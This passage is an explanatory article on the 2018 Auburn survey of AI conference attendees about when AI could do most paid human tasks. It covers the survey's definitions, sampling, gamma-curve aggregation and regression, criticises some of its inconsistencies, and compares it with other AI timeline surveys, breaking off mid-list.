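# The 2018 Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee survey on when AI could do most paid human tasks

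## What did the survey mean by transformative AI, and whom did it ask?

In the summer of 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee of Auburn University surveyed people attending three artificial intelligence (AI) conferences about when AI would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. They published the results as a preprint, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), then as a journal article, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). All three worked in the university's business school, where Gruetzemacher was writing a doctoral dissertation on forecasting AI. They presented the survey as an aid to policy makers, who need some idea of the timing to prepare. The median estimates were that AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts for a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% and 99%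 of the tasks were 25 and 50 years, respectively.

Earlier surveys had mostly asked when AI would match people across all kinds of tasks, which is called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), among other names. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought it was better to ask about nearer and more concrete scenarios, because large advances in AI could change the course of later research in complicated ways. A specialist might be able to judge what it would take to automate half of paid tasks without having to imagine AI that does AI research, a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a sudden change in the price of computing.

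### Tasks, jobs and kinds of system

The preprint defines transformative AI as AI that "significantly transforms society by replacing humans" in half or more of economically useful work. This definition covers both an AI that matched people at every kind of task and a collection of limited programs that together did half the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such a broad term is hard to forecast, so they asked about several scenarios, each defined by a percentage of "human tasks".

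Human tasks are all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay, and a job is made up of many of them. In the preprint's example, AI might do 50% of what a lawyer typically does without replacing the lawyer entirely. A forecast that AI will be able to do half of human tasks therefore doesn't imply that half of all workers will lose their jobs. Read literally, it doesn't imply that AI will be able to do half of all work either, because the definition counts each distinct task once, however many people do it, and gives no weight to hours or wages.

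The scenarios also differ in the kind of AI that does the tasks. A narrow system is built for a single task or class of tasks, though many narrow systems together might cover a large share of human tasks. A broadly capable system is a single algorithm that people can use for a wide variety of tasks, and the most capable of these systems approach AGI.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler has given the fullest statement of the idea that narrow systems could add up to something very powerful. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from what AI developers produce, which is systems that provide services by performing tasks, whereas earlier writers on superintelligence had usually pictured one mind-like agent pursuing goals. As the services multiply, they automate more human tasks, including those of AI research, which speeds up the development of further services. Drexler calls the end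 point comprehensive AI services, a body of narrow and broad services that can handle nearly any task, including developing new services. An agent would be one product among others, and progress would not depend on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had this model in mind when they asked about narrow systems covering 90% or 99% of human tasks.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defined five scenarios, three in which narrow systems could do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks and two in which broadly capable systems could do 90% or 99%. They left out a broad scenario at 50% because they could not picture a broadly capable system that could do only half of human tasks.

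For the narrow scenarios, the questionnaire asked when it would be feasible for AI systems, collectively, to accomplish a given percentage of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. It never used "transformative AI" or any of the terms for human-level AI. This is an advantage because people disagree about what AGI is and whether the notion makes sense, and someone who thinks the word is meaningless can still estimate a percentage of tasks.

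Respondents forecast what AI would be technically able to do, not whether it would transform society. Whether employers then replace people also depends on price, law and habit. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee themselves made the inference from "AI could do half the tasks" to "AI has transformed society", and they say the study supports no conclusions about economic impact. The percentages are also less concrete than they look, since respondents had no list of all human tasks to count against. And the standard of a "typical human" is ambiguous for skilled work. A typical human cannot draft a merger agreement, so a respondent who took the phrase literally would set a much lower bar than one who read it as "typical lawyer".

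### Other meanings of the term

The term was not new in 2018. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had used it to explain the priorities of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Roughly, transformative AI there means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

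- by being able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- by being able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over 50% of world wages;
- by being itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

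The criterion of jobs and wages is close to the Auburn definition, but it includes a condition on cost and measures work by jobs or pay rather than by tasks. Karnofsky thought AI meeting this criterion would probably, though not certainly, bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues count AI as transformative once it replaces people in half of economically useful work. The other two criteria have no counterpart in the survey, though an AI that greatly sped up one important science could change the world while doing only a small fraction of human tasks.

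Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. The organisation meant a transition like the one that followed the first industrial revolution. On Open Philanthropy's six measures of human empowerment and well-being, that was a far larger change than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the world wars.

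Economists have since adopted the term without agreeing on a definition. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list nine "Grand Challenges" for the subject, from economic growth to safety risks. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) notes that the definition is still debated, and restates Karnofsky's version, adding that the transition would take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use the term more strictly, to mean a suite of algorithms that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Even the survey's 99% scenarios fall slightly short of that standard, since it requires every task. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" can therefore differ by decades solely because they define the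 term differently.

Gruetzemacher came to see the looseness as a problem and worked on it with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), they compared four existing definitions and found all of them inadequate for forecasting. One was Gruetzemacher's own, whose 50% line, they wrote, "only offers a lower bound". They proposed defining the term by its effect on society, with irreversible change at the core of the definition. Their first version distinguished two levels, which became three in the final version, *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022).

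Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one domain or sector, much as nuclear weapons permanently altered the calculations of great powers in war but affected ordinary life far less than electricity did. The term "transformative AI", used on its own, means AI that changes society as a whole as much as a single general purpose technology, such as electricity or the internal combustion engine, has in the past. Radically transformative AI is comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled populations. The industrial revolution mechanised their economies and coincided with a sharp break in long-run measures of health, wealth and political freedom.

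Most of the survey's thresholds correspond to radically transformative AI. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give Drexler's comprehensive AI services and the survey's broadly capable system as examples of this level. That covers the broad scenarios and, by close analogy, narrow systems that can do 90% or 99% of human tasks. Narrow systems at 50% are harder to place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention fast and widespread automation of jobs as an extreme case of AI that is transformative but not radically transformative, whereas Karnofsky's wage criterion would rank something similar with the industrial revolution. These systems seem to fit best on the boundary between the two levels. No threshold corresponds to narrowly transformative AI, which might transform only a single domain. Drone swarms, one of the paper's examples, could permanently change warfare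 while doing almost none of the tasks people do for pay.

Any placing of the survey's thresholds, which describe abilities, on these levels of consequences is conjecture. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that one can only hypothesise about which abilities would have which consequences.

### The sample

Two of the three conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), were mainstream meetings that ran consecutively in Stockholm from 10 to 19 July 2018. The third was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), in Prague from 21 to 25 August. It combined the annual conference on artificial general intelligence with a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures and a workshop on neural-symbolic learning. These were a small part of Gruetzemacher's doctoral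 fieldwork, which included travel to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries, according to the Foresight Institute profile page *Ross Gruetzemacher*.

The researchers picked attendees at random, asked them to take part, and emailed a link to those who agreed, followed by up to two reminders. They collected 406 addresses this way and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete. The preprint gives an overall completion rate of 40.4%, which is a share of the addresses collected. The rate among everyone approached can't be calculated from the preprint, because it does not give the number who declined on the spot.

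The completion rates printed for the separate venues do not match the reported counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 119 complete responses from 286 addresses for ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and 45 from 120 for the HLAI conference in Prague, which works out to about 41.6% and 37.5%. The preprint instead gives 37.5% for Stockholm and 50.6% for Prague. Those percentages would be right if there had been 317 addresses from Stockholm and 89 from Prague. These also sum to 406, so the two sets of figures may come from different ways of sorting the same list. The discrepancy does not affect the forecasts, but it leaves unclear whether the people in Prague were more or less willing than the others to finish the questionnaire.

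Karnofsky had worried, about earlier surveys, that people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology and so inclined to give early dates. This concern applies most to the attendees of a meeting devoted to human-level AI, who supplied 27% of the complete responses and did expect the scenarios sooner than the other respondents. The researchers recorded where they had met each respondent, so they could at least separate the groups. They also sorted respondents into six roles: graduate student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder. Seven people, who worked in fields such as human resources, sales and journalism, fitted none of these roles. The researchers excluded them from the statistical analysis as non-experts, which reduced the sample to 157. According to the preprint, it included only seven women.

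### The questions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues refined the main questions through interviews with machine learning experts. The questionnaire had sixteen questions:

- One asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly complete at fixed dates: at present, in five years and in ten years.
- Five covered the scenarios. For each, respondents gave the number of years until the probability of its being feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%.
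- Two concerned computing power. Respondents saw a plot from the AI company OpenAI in which the computation used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 3.5 months over six years, and gave the probability of the trend continuing for five and for ten more years. They then estimated how much faster AI research would go if every researcher had unlimited computing power.
- Four were calibration questions about the near future, a check on how well each respondent forecasts. Not all of them had come due when the preprint appeared.
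- Four asked for first name, last name, employer and job title.

Each scenario question used three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, because three points are enough to fit a probability curve for each person. The individual curves can then be used to produce a curve for the group. The scenarios appeared on three pages in ascending order, from 50% of human tasks to 99%, so everyone gave dates for the easier scenarios before seeing the harder ones.

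Respondents could enter any number of years but could not choose "never", an option the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had offered in an earlier survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee later treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and some respondents confirmed in the comment boxes that this was what their enormous numbers meant. Some people filled in only one part of a question with several parts, which the software allowed, and this left gaps in the data. Of those who finished the survey, 54 left a total of 119 comments.

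### From "transformative AI" to "labor displacement"

The preprint appeared in January 2019, and the article followed in December 2020 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The article had the same three authors and largely the same headline numbers (21.5% became 22%), but it replaced "transformative AI" with "extreme labor displacement" and the "experts" of the preprint's subtitle with "practitioners". Its abstract gives no reason for the new terms. The intended audience also changed. The preprint closes by addressing the public and policy makers, while the article's abstract urges researchers on the future of work to take the extreme scenarios more seriously because, it says, previous work had ignored them.

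"Practitioners" is the more accurate word for a sample that ranged from graduate students to company founders. "Labor displacement" is less apt, because it suggests people losing work, and the questions were about what AI could feasibly do. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report a median forecast for "90% labor displacement", they mean that AI will be able to do 90% of human tasks, and the lawyer in the preprint's example might still have a job. Gruetzemacher kept the older term, "transformative AI", in the July 2020 dissertation that includes the survey. The dissertation is titled *Forecasting Transformative AI* and lists the definition of the term among its theoretical contributions.

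## What did the respondents forecast, and how sound is the analysis?

The median estimates were that AI could do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. Individual answers covered the whole range of possible percentages, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that the medians therefore have minimal value as quantitative forecasts. Respondents disagreed even about the present, so they must have differed over what AI could already do, or over what counts as a task and as doing it.

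### The five scenarios

These were the median answers for each scenario, in years from 2018:

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Broadly capable system, 90% of tasks | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| Broadly capable system, 99% of tasks | 30 | 50 | 100 |

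On these figures, narrow systems take as long to go from 90% of tasks to 99% as they do to reach 90%. A single broadly capable system reaches 90% of tasks 7.5 years later than a collection of narrow ones, but both reach 99% at the same time. The first row agrees fairly well with the separate question about task shares, where medians of 40% after five years and 60% after ten would put half of tasks at seven or eight years, compared with ten in the table.

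The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents gave very distant dates. For a 50% chance of a broadly capable system doing 99% of tasks, the mean answer was 106 years and the median was 50 years.

The abstract of the 2020 article conflicts with this table on one figure. It gives median forecasts for a 10% chance as 10 years for 90% of tasks and 15 years for 99%. The 10-year figure matches the preprint, but for 99% of tasks the preprint has 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one. Fifteen years is the preprint's figure for a broadly capable system at 90% of tasks, so it was most likely mislabeled in the abstract. A new analysis could also have changed the number, but the medians for a 50% chance of 90% and 99% of tasks are the same in both versions. The discrepancy matters because the abstract's argument that researchers should take the extreme scenarios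 seriously relies on these 10% dates. For a 10% chance of 99% of tasks, 25 to 30 years is the safer figure to quote.

### From individual answers to a group curve

Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers to get a probability for every year. A gamma distribution describes quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as waiting times. Two numbers determine its curve. The shape controls how lopsided the curve is, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. The researchers chose the values that minimized the total squared error.

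Take a respondent who answered 10, 25 and 50 years. A gamma with shape 3 and a scale of 9.35 years fits almost perfectly. For that shape, the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

1 − e^(−x) (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t / 9.35

and it reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at about 10.3, 25.0 and 49.8 years.

Other answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot match every set of three points. Someone who gave the median answers for the 50% scenario (5, 10 and 28.5 years) would expect a fast start and a long tail. A gamma curve with shape 2 that reaches 50% at 10 years reaches 10% at 3.2 years instead of 5, and 90% at 23.2 years instead of 28.5. Raising the shape improves the 10% figure but worsens the 90% figure.

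The researchers then combined the fitted curves into a median aggregate forecast by taking the median of their probabilities for each year. This forecast reaches a 50% probability at 11.6 years for narrow systems that can do half of human tasks. For 90% of tasks, it reaches that probability at 24.8 years for narrow systems and 33.2 years for a broadly capable system. For 99% of tasks, the figures are 50.4 years for narrow systems and 56.5 years for a broadly capable one.

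Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much such choices matter using the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a larger survey whose organisers also fitted gamma distributions to sets of three answers. Some individual fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distributions with flexible curves that passed exactly through every answer hardly changed the group result.

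The Auburn results are similarly robust. Adamczewski points out that taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. Any gap between the median aggregate forecast and the plain medians in the table must therefore come from the fitting, or from respondents who were included in only one of the calculations. The largest gap is 6.5 years, for a 50% chance of a broadly capable system at the 99% level, and most gaps are under two years.

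The choice between a median and a mean has a much larger effect. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, who ran the first round of the larger survey in 2016, averaged the individual probabilities. Suppose three people put the chance of some event within ten years at 2%, 5% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 22%. If they put the chance within sixty years at 40%, 95% and 99%, the median is 95% and the mean is 78%. Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it in every question examined, so using the median makes the group look more certain about the timing.

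If the same is true of the Auburn data, averaging the probabilities would have made the 10% dates earlier and the 90% dates later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify the median by citing evidence that it beats quantile aggregation, which combines the years given for each probability, but this evidence doesn't show that the median beats averaging probabilities. Adamczewski also preferred the median, but mainly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. Neither method is clearly right, so the survey's 10% dates may be too late, which matters to planners worried about early arrival.

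The preprint's plots also show 95% confidence bands around the group curves. To produce them, the researchers redrew the sample at random 10,000 times and recalculated the curve each time, a method called bootstrapping. The bands indicate how much the group curves might shift with a different draw of respondents, and they are far narrower than the spread of opinion. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

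### Respondents who thought it would never happen

Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which counted as "never". All fifteen did so for both 99% scenarios, eight for a broadly capable system at 90%, six for narrow systems at 90% and five for narrow systems at 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded each of these answers from the numerical analysis of that scenario.

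This biases the results towards earlier dates, since the people removed are those who expected the longest wait. The median of all 164 respondents lies between the 82nd and 83rd earliest forecasts, which is about the 55th percentile of the 149 who remain after fifteen are removed. The true median for the 99% scenarios is therefore somewhat later than the reported one, or the same if enough people gave the round answer of 50 years. A shift of five percentile points is unlikely to change the overall findings.

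The means are distorted more. The mean forecast for a 90% chance of narrow systems doing 90% of tasks is 184 years, but for 99% of tasks it is 175. No one could consistently expect the harder goal to be reached first. The mean for 99% of tasks is probably lower because it leaves out all fifteen sceptics, while the mean for 90% of tasks leaves out only six, so some people with very late dates count only in the mean for 90% of tasks.

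The exclusion was unnecessary because the analysis used medians, which can include a respondent who thinks a scenario impossible as a flat line at 0%. The rule may also have excluded some people who did not mean "never". Someone who gave 100 years for a 50% chance and 10,000 years for a 90% chance has serious doubts but still expects the scenario to happen.

### The gap between the conferences

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression to find out which kinds of respondent gave earlier dates. It estimated how much the answers differed with each of four traits (occupational role, region of residence, conference and gender) while holding the other three constant. For each scenario, the researchers modelled the logarithm of the years to a 50% chance and the logarithm of the gap between the 10% and 90% dates, which they used as a measure of uncertainty.

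Because of the logarithms, a coefficient works as a multiplier. For a broadly capable system at 99%, the coefficient for attending the HLAI conference is −0.774, and e^(−0.774) is 0.46 (taking the logarithms as natural ones, the default in the software the researchers used). An HLAI conference attendee's forecast was thus about 54% shorter than that of a similar person at the mainstream conferences, or 23 years where the other gave 50. The other scenarios convert in the same way:

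| Scenario | Coefficient for 50% date | p-value | Forecast shorter by | 10–90% range narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems, 50% | −0.378 | 0.061 | 31% | 41% |
| Narrow systems, 90% | −0.676 | 0.002 | 49% | 57% |
| Broadly capable system, 90% | −0.687 | under 0.001 | 50% | 51% |
| Narrow systems, 99% | −0.624 | 0.002 | 46% | 46% |
| Broadly capable system, 99% | −0.774 | under 0.001 | 54% | 53% |

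A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The preprint's abstract calls the effect of the conference significant for all forecasts, but the p-value for the date of the 50% scenario is 0.061, which is significant only at the looser threshold of 0.1. The article's abstract more carefully describes forecasts for the coming decade as similar across the conferences and reports a significant difference only for the more extreme scenarios. It also gives the HLAI conference attendees' median forecast for a 50% chance of AI doing 90% of tasks as 15 years. The median for the whole sample was 25 years, so the median for the mainstream attendees alone must have been at least 25.

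The gap between the conferences is the regression's best-supported finding. Nine of the ten coefficients for conference (five for the date, five for the range) have p-values below 0.05. The other 90 coefficients are for role, region and gender, and four of them have p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. The regression cannot explain why the conferences differ. Working on human-level AI may give people a better idea of how near it is, or people who already think it is near may choose to work on it.

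Both abstracts also describe the HLAI conference attendees as less uncertain or more precise. Their ranges are narrower in years, but largely because they gave earlier dates. Halving all three answers also halves the range between the first and last. In the last three rows of the table, the range shrinks by almost exactly the same proportion as the forecast, so relative to the length of their forecasts, these attendees were no more certain than anyone else. The range shrinks noticeably more than the forecast only for narrow systems at 50% and 90%.

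Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the two equations together using seemingly unrelated regressions, a method that can improve precision when a person's errors in the two equations are related. Here both equations contain the same predictors, so the coefficients are identical to those from ordinary least squares, the standard method. In one scenario, a test suggested that the size of the errors varied between respondents. The researchers responded that their model then reduces to ordinary least squares, but this does not solve the problem, because uneven errors make the p-values from ordinary least squares unreliable too. The usual remedy is to compute standard errors that allow for uneven errors.

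### Calibration and the near-term questions

Some of the four calibration questions about near-term events were still open in January 2019, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried a shortcut they call naive calibration. They reasoned that nobody without inside information should give a future event a 0% or 100% chance, and flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had done so at least once.

They then added the flag to the regression as another trait. It had no clear relation to the dates people gave, but it was associated with a wider range between the 10% and 90% dates in both 99% scenarios, about 84% wider for a broadly capable system (p = 0.011). The interpretation depends on which group the researchers coded as 1, which is unclear from the preprint. If it was the flagged group, people who were overconfident about the near future were unusually cautious about the distant one, which would be odd.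 The result would be expected if 1 meant unflagged, since people who avoided extreme answers would then have been more cautious throughout.

The preprint's main evidence that the flag improved the model is a rise in R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictors explain. For a broadly capable system at 99%, R² rose from 7.5% to 9.4% for the date and from 5.6% to 11.4% for the range. But the starting values match, to four decimal places, those printed for narrow systems at 99%, which suggests a copying error. For several other scenarios, R² falls when the flag is added. Ordinary R² cannot fall when a model gains a predictor and the data stay the same, so the figures are either adjusted for the number of predictors or wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results inconclusive and recommend a more careful experiment. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments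 using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) later reported an exploratory study of an app meant to train forecasters to be less overconfident.

Respondents in Stockholm estimated the chance that OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. The system lost both its matches against professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018, then beat the reigning champions in April 2019. Respondents in Prague were asked whether deepfakes, realistic fabricated videos, would affect the American elections in November 2018. No documented case emerged.

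Everyone answered two questions about self-driving cars. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves within a limited area or set of conditions, and level 5 vehicles would drive themselves anywhere a person could drive. By the end of 2019, the company Waymo was giving a small number of passengers rides without a driver near Phoenix, so the outcome for level 4 depends on what "available" meant. No level 5 vehicle was available by the end of 2021. The remaining question was about the quality of milestones reached by the AI company DeepMind, but the preprint describes it too briefly for anyone to determine the outcome.

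Readers cannot judge from these outcomes how well the group forecast, because the preprint omits the probabilities that respondents gave. The abstract and highlights of the 2020 article don't include any calibration result either. Four questions are too few to rate an individual, but the answers of 157 people could have indicated whether the group tended to expect progress too soon.

### Computing power

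One forecast can be checked directly. The group's median aggregate forecast was a better than 75% chance that the trend in Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's OpenAI plot would continue for ten more years.

A doubling every 3.5 months is growth of about elevenfold a year, or about 20 billion-fold over ten years. Nobody could have paid for that much computation. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and the price of computation halved every year, which is a generous assumption, a run that kept up with this trend would still cost about $20 trillion in 2028, roughly the annual output of the United States in 2018. Training computation kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four- to fivefold a year for frontier models. Even fivefold annual growth comes to about 10 million-fold over a decade, roughly 2,000 times less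 than under the trend that respondents thought likely to last.

Perhaps the respondents judged the straight line on the plot without working out where it led. This is still a reason for caution about the rest of the survey, because the question concerned a measured quantity close to many respondents' own work, and they could have found the problem with simple arithmetic.

Of the respondents, 51.2% expected unlimited computing power to at least double the rate of progress in AI research. The article's highlights cite the forecasts about computing as a sign that extreme labour-displacing AI is plausible within the decade. That inference is weak to the extent that it relies on the 3.5-month doubling, and nearly half of the respondents thought that even unlimited computing power would not double the rate of progress.

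## How do the forecasts compare with other surveys and with automation since 2018?

The oldest known poll of experts on human-level AI dates from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it, but it is unclear whether he ran it, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described a small survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Later researchers usually cite that survey under Baum's name. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups, ranging from participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI to the field's most cited authors. Before the Auburn survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) also surveyed machine learning researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and Walsh (2017) surveyed AI and robotics experts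 in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

| Survey | Sample | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computers with intelligence at adult human level | 2022 (median choice, no probabilities) |
| Goertzel and colleagues, 2009 | 21 attendees of a general-AI conference | AI that passes the Turing test | 2040 |
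| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | AI that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two machine learning conferences | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
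| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 attendees of three AI conferences | Narrow systems that do 90% of human tasks | 2043 |
| Same | Same | Narrow systems that do 99% of human tasks | 2068 |

The 1972 date is rough because respondents seem to have had only about five periods to choose from. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but these add up to 62 and are probably numbers of people. If so, 44 of the 62 expected to wait 50 years or more.

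Gruetzemacher and colleagues list Walsh's two expert medians in the wrong order. Walsh's paper gives 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, with updates up to January 2024) lists them correctly. The error hardly matters, because a four-year difference means little when respondents chose from a short menu of dates and both medians are interpolated between 2050 and 2075.

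The table shows little sign that stricter definitions produce later dates, although Grace and colleagues point out that they should. Their respondents considered machines that were better and cheaper than human workers at every task. Walsh's experts considered machines that only matched a typical human in most professions, yet their dates were no earlier. In the Auburn survey, people considered several thresholds in one sitting and gave clearly later dates for the higher ones. This is better evidence of how much the definition matters than any comparison between surveys, although seeing the thresholds in ascending order may have encouraged people to keep raising their numbers.

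The surveys also differ in how they let people answer "never". Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, which 16.5% of respondents ticked when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%. The Auburn survey had no such box, but 9% entered a number large enough to count as "never" for the 99% scenarios. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. These questions are too different for a strict comparison, but the Auburn survey may have missed some people who would have ticked a "never" box.

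### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years for all tasks and within 122 years for all occupations.

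The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the forecast for occupations was again more than sixty years later than the one for tasks.

They do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. People who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular ones, including truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first could well make full automation seem further away. Only those who forecast the automation of tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

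Respondents who name the year in which the chance will reach 50% consistently expect AI sooner than those who give the chance for a fixed year. In the 2023 survey, those who named a year put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about tasks and had every respondent name years. In the other surveys, both choices are associated with earlier dates. The Auburn dates are not necessarily wrong, since nobody has shown which wording gives more accurate forecasts, but the pattern is a reason not to read them as forecasts about jobs. Researchers asked directly about all occupations have given dates in the twenty-second century.

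### Forecasts from people who work on general AI

Attendees of the HLAI conference gave much earlier dates than the other Auburn respondents. The conference incorporated the 2018 meeting of the series that had also supplied the 2009 sample and one of Müller and Bostrom's groups. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among attendees of the general-AI conferences, 2048 among those of the philosophy conference, and 2050 among both the Greek AI association and the most cited authors. AI Impacts mistakenly lists the whole sample's median, 2040, for the most cited authors, which hides the ten-year difference between them and the general-AI attendees.

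AI Impacts considers self-selection and relevant expertise as possible explanations for the earlier dates, and adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

Walsh suspected that the general-AI group was predisposed to early dates, and noted that its members were also the most likely to respond. About 65% of them answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, compared with 29% of the most cited authors. Walsh's own survey included 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI, most of them presumably not experts, and their median forecast was 2039. People without expertise can therefore give early dates too, perhaps just because they are interested in AI.

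The general-AI researchers' early dates look better in hindsight than those of their more cautious colleagues. The 2009 group's median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Longer and harder versions of the test exist, but for this version even the optimistic group's median date was about fifteen years too late. Their better record does not prove that they knew more, since a group that was merely optimistic would also look good after fast progress.

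Grace and colleagues also found a regional difference that the Auburn survey did not. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America, and later rounds found a gap in the same direction. By contrast, the Auburn regression coefficients imply that respondents living in Asia gave dates roughly 50% to 85% further off than similar respondents living in North America, although the preprint doesn't test that difference. This may be because Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded where people lived, while Grace and colleagues recorded where they had studied, and many researchers from Asia work elsewhere.

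### One survey, several headline dates

AI Impacts lists the Auburn survey's dates as 2046, 2074 and 2117 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. These come from the median aggregate forecast for a broadly capable system that can do 99% of human tasks. The plain median answer for a 50% chance of that scenario was 50 years, or 2068. For narrow systems that can do 90% of tasks, it was 25 years, or 2043. Dates quoted from the survey for a 50% chance can therefore differ by 31 years, depending on which scenario and forecast are used.

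The choice of headline date affects how the survey compares with others. In AI Impacts' summary of the field, median dates for a 50% chance range from 2035 to 2074, and the 2074 date comes from the Auburn survey. If the headline were 2043 instead, the Auburn date would be earlier than the one from any round of the survey that Grace and colleagues run.

Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) charts the answers about when narrow systems could do 99% of paid human tasks, which have a median of 2068. The site's researchers chose this scenario because they judged it the most comparable with the chart's two other surveys. That is reasonable for the 2022 round of Grace's survey, which covered every task, but less so for the other survey, whose threshold was 90%.

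### Surveys since 2018

In the other survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues questioned authors from two machine learning conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. One was the 2018 ICML, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues had also recruited. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their 289 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, 17 years later than the Auburn survey's date for narrow systems being able to do 90% of tasks.

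Much of that gap probably comes from the form of the question. Zhang and colleagues had some people name years and others give probabilities, and the 2060 figure combines the two. According to Our World in Data, those who named years, as everyone in the Auburn survey did, gave a 50% chance by 2050. This leaves a gap of seven years, for which there are two obvious candidates:

- The standard was higher. Machines had to beat the median person paid to do a task, whereas in the Auburn survey they had only to match a "typical human", who might never have done it.
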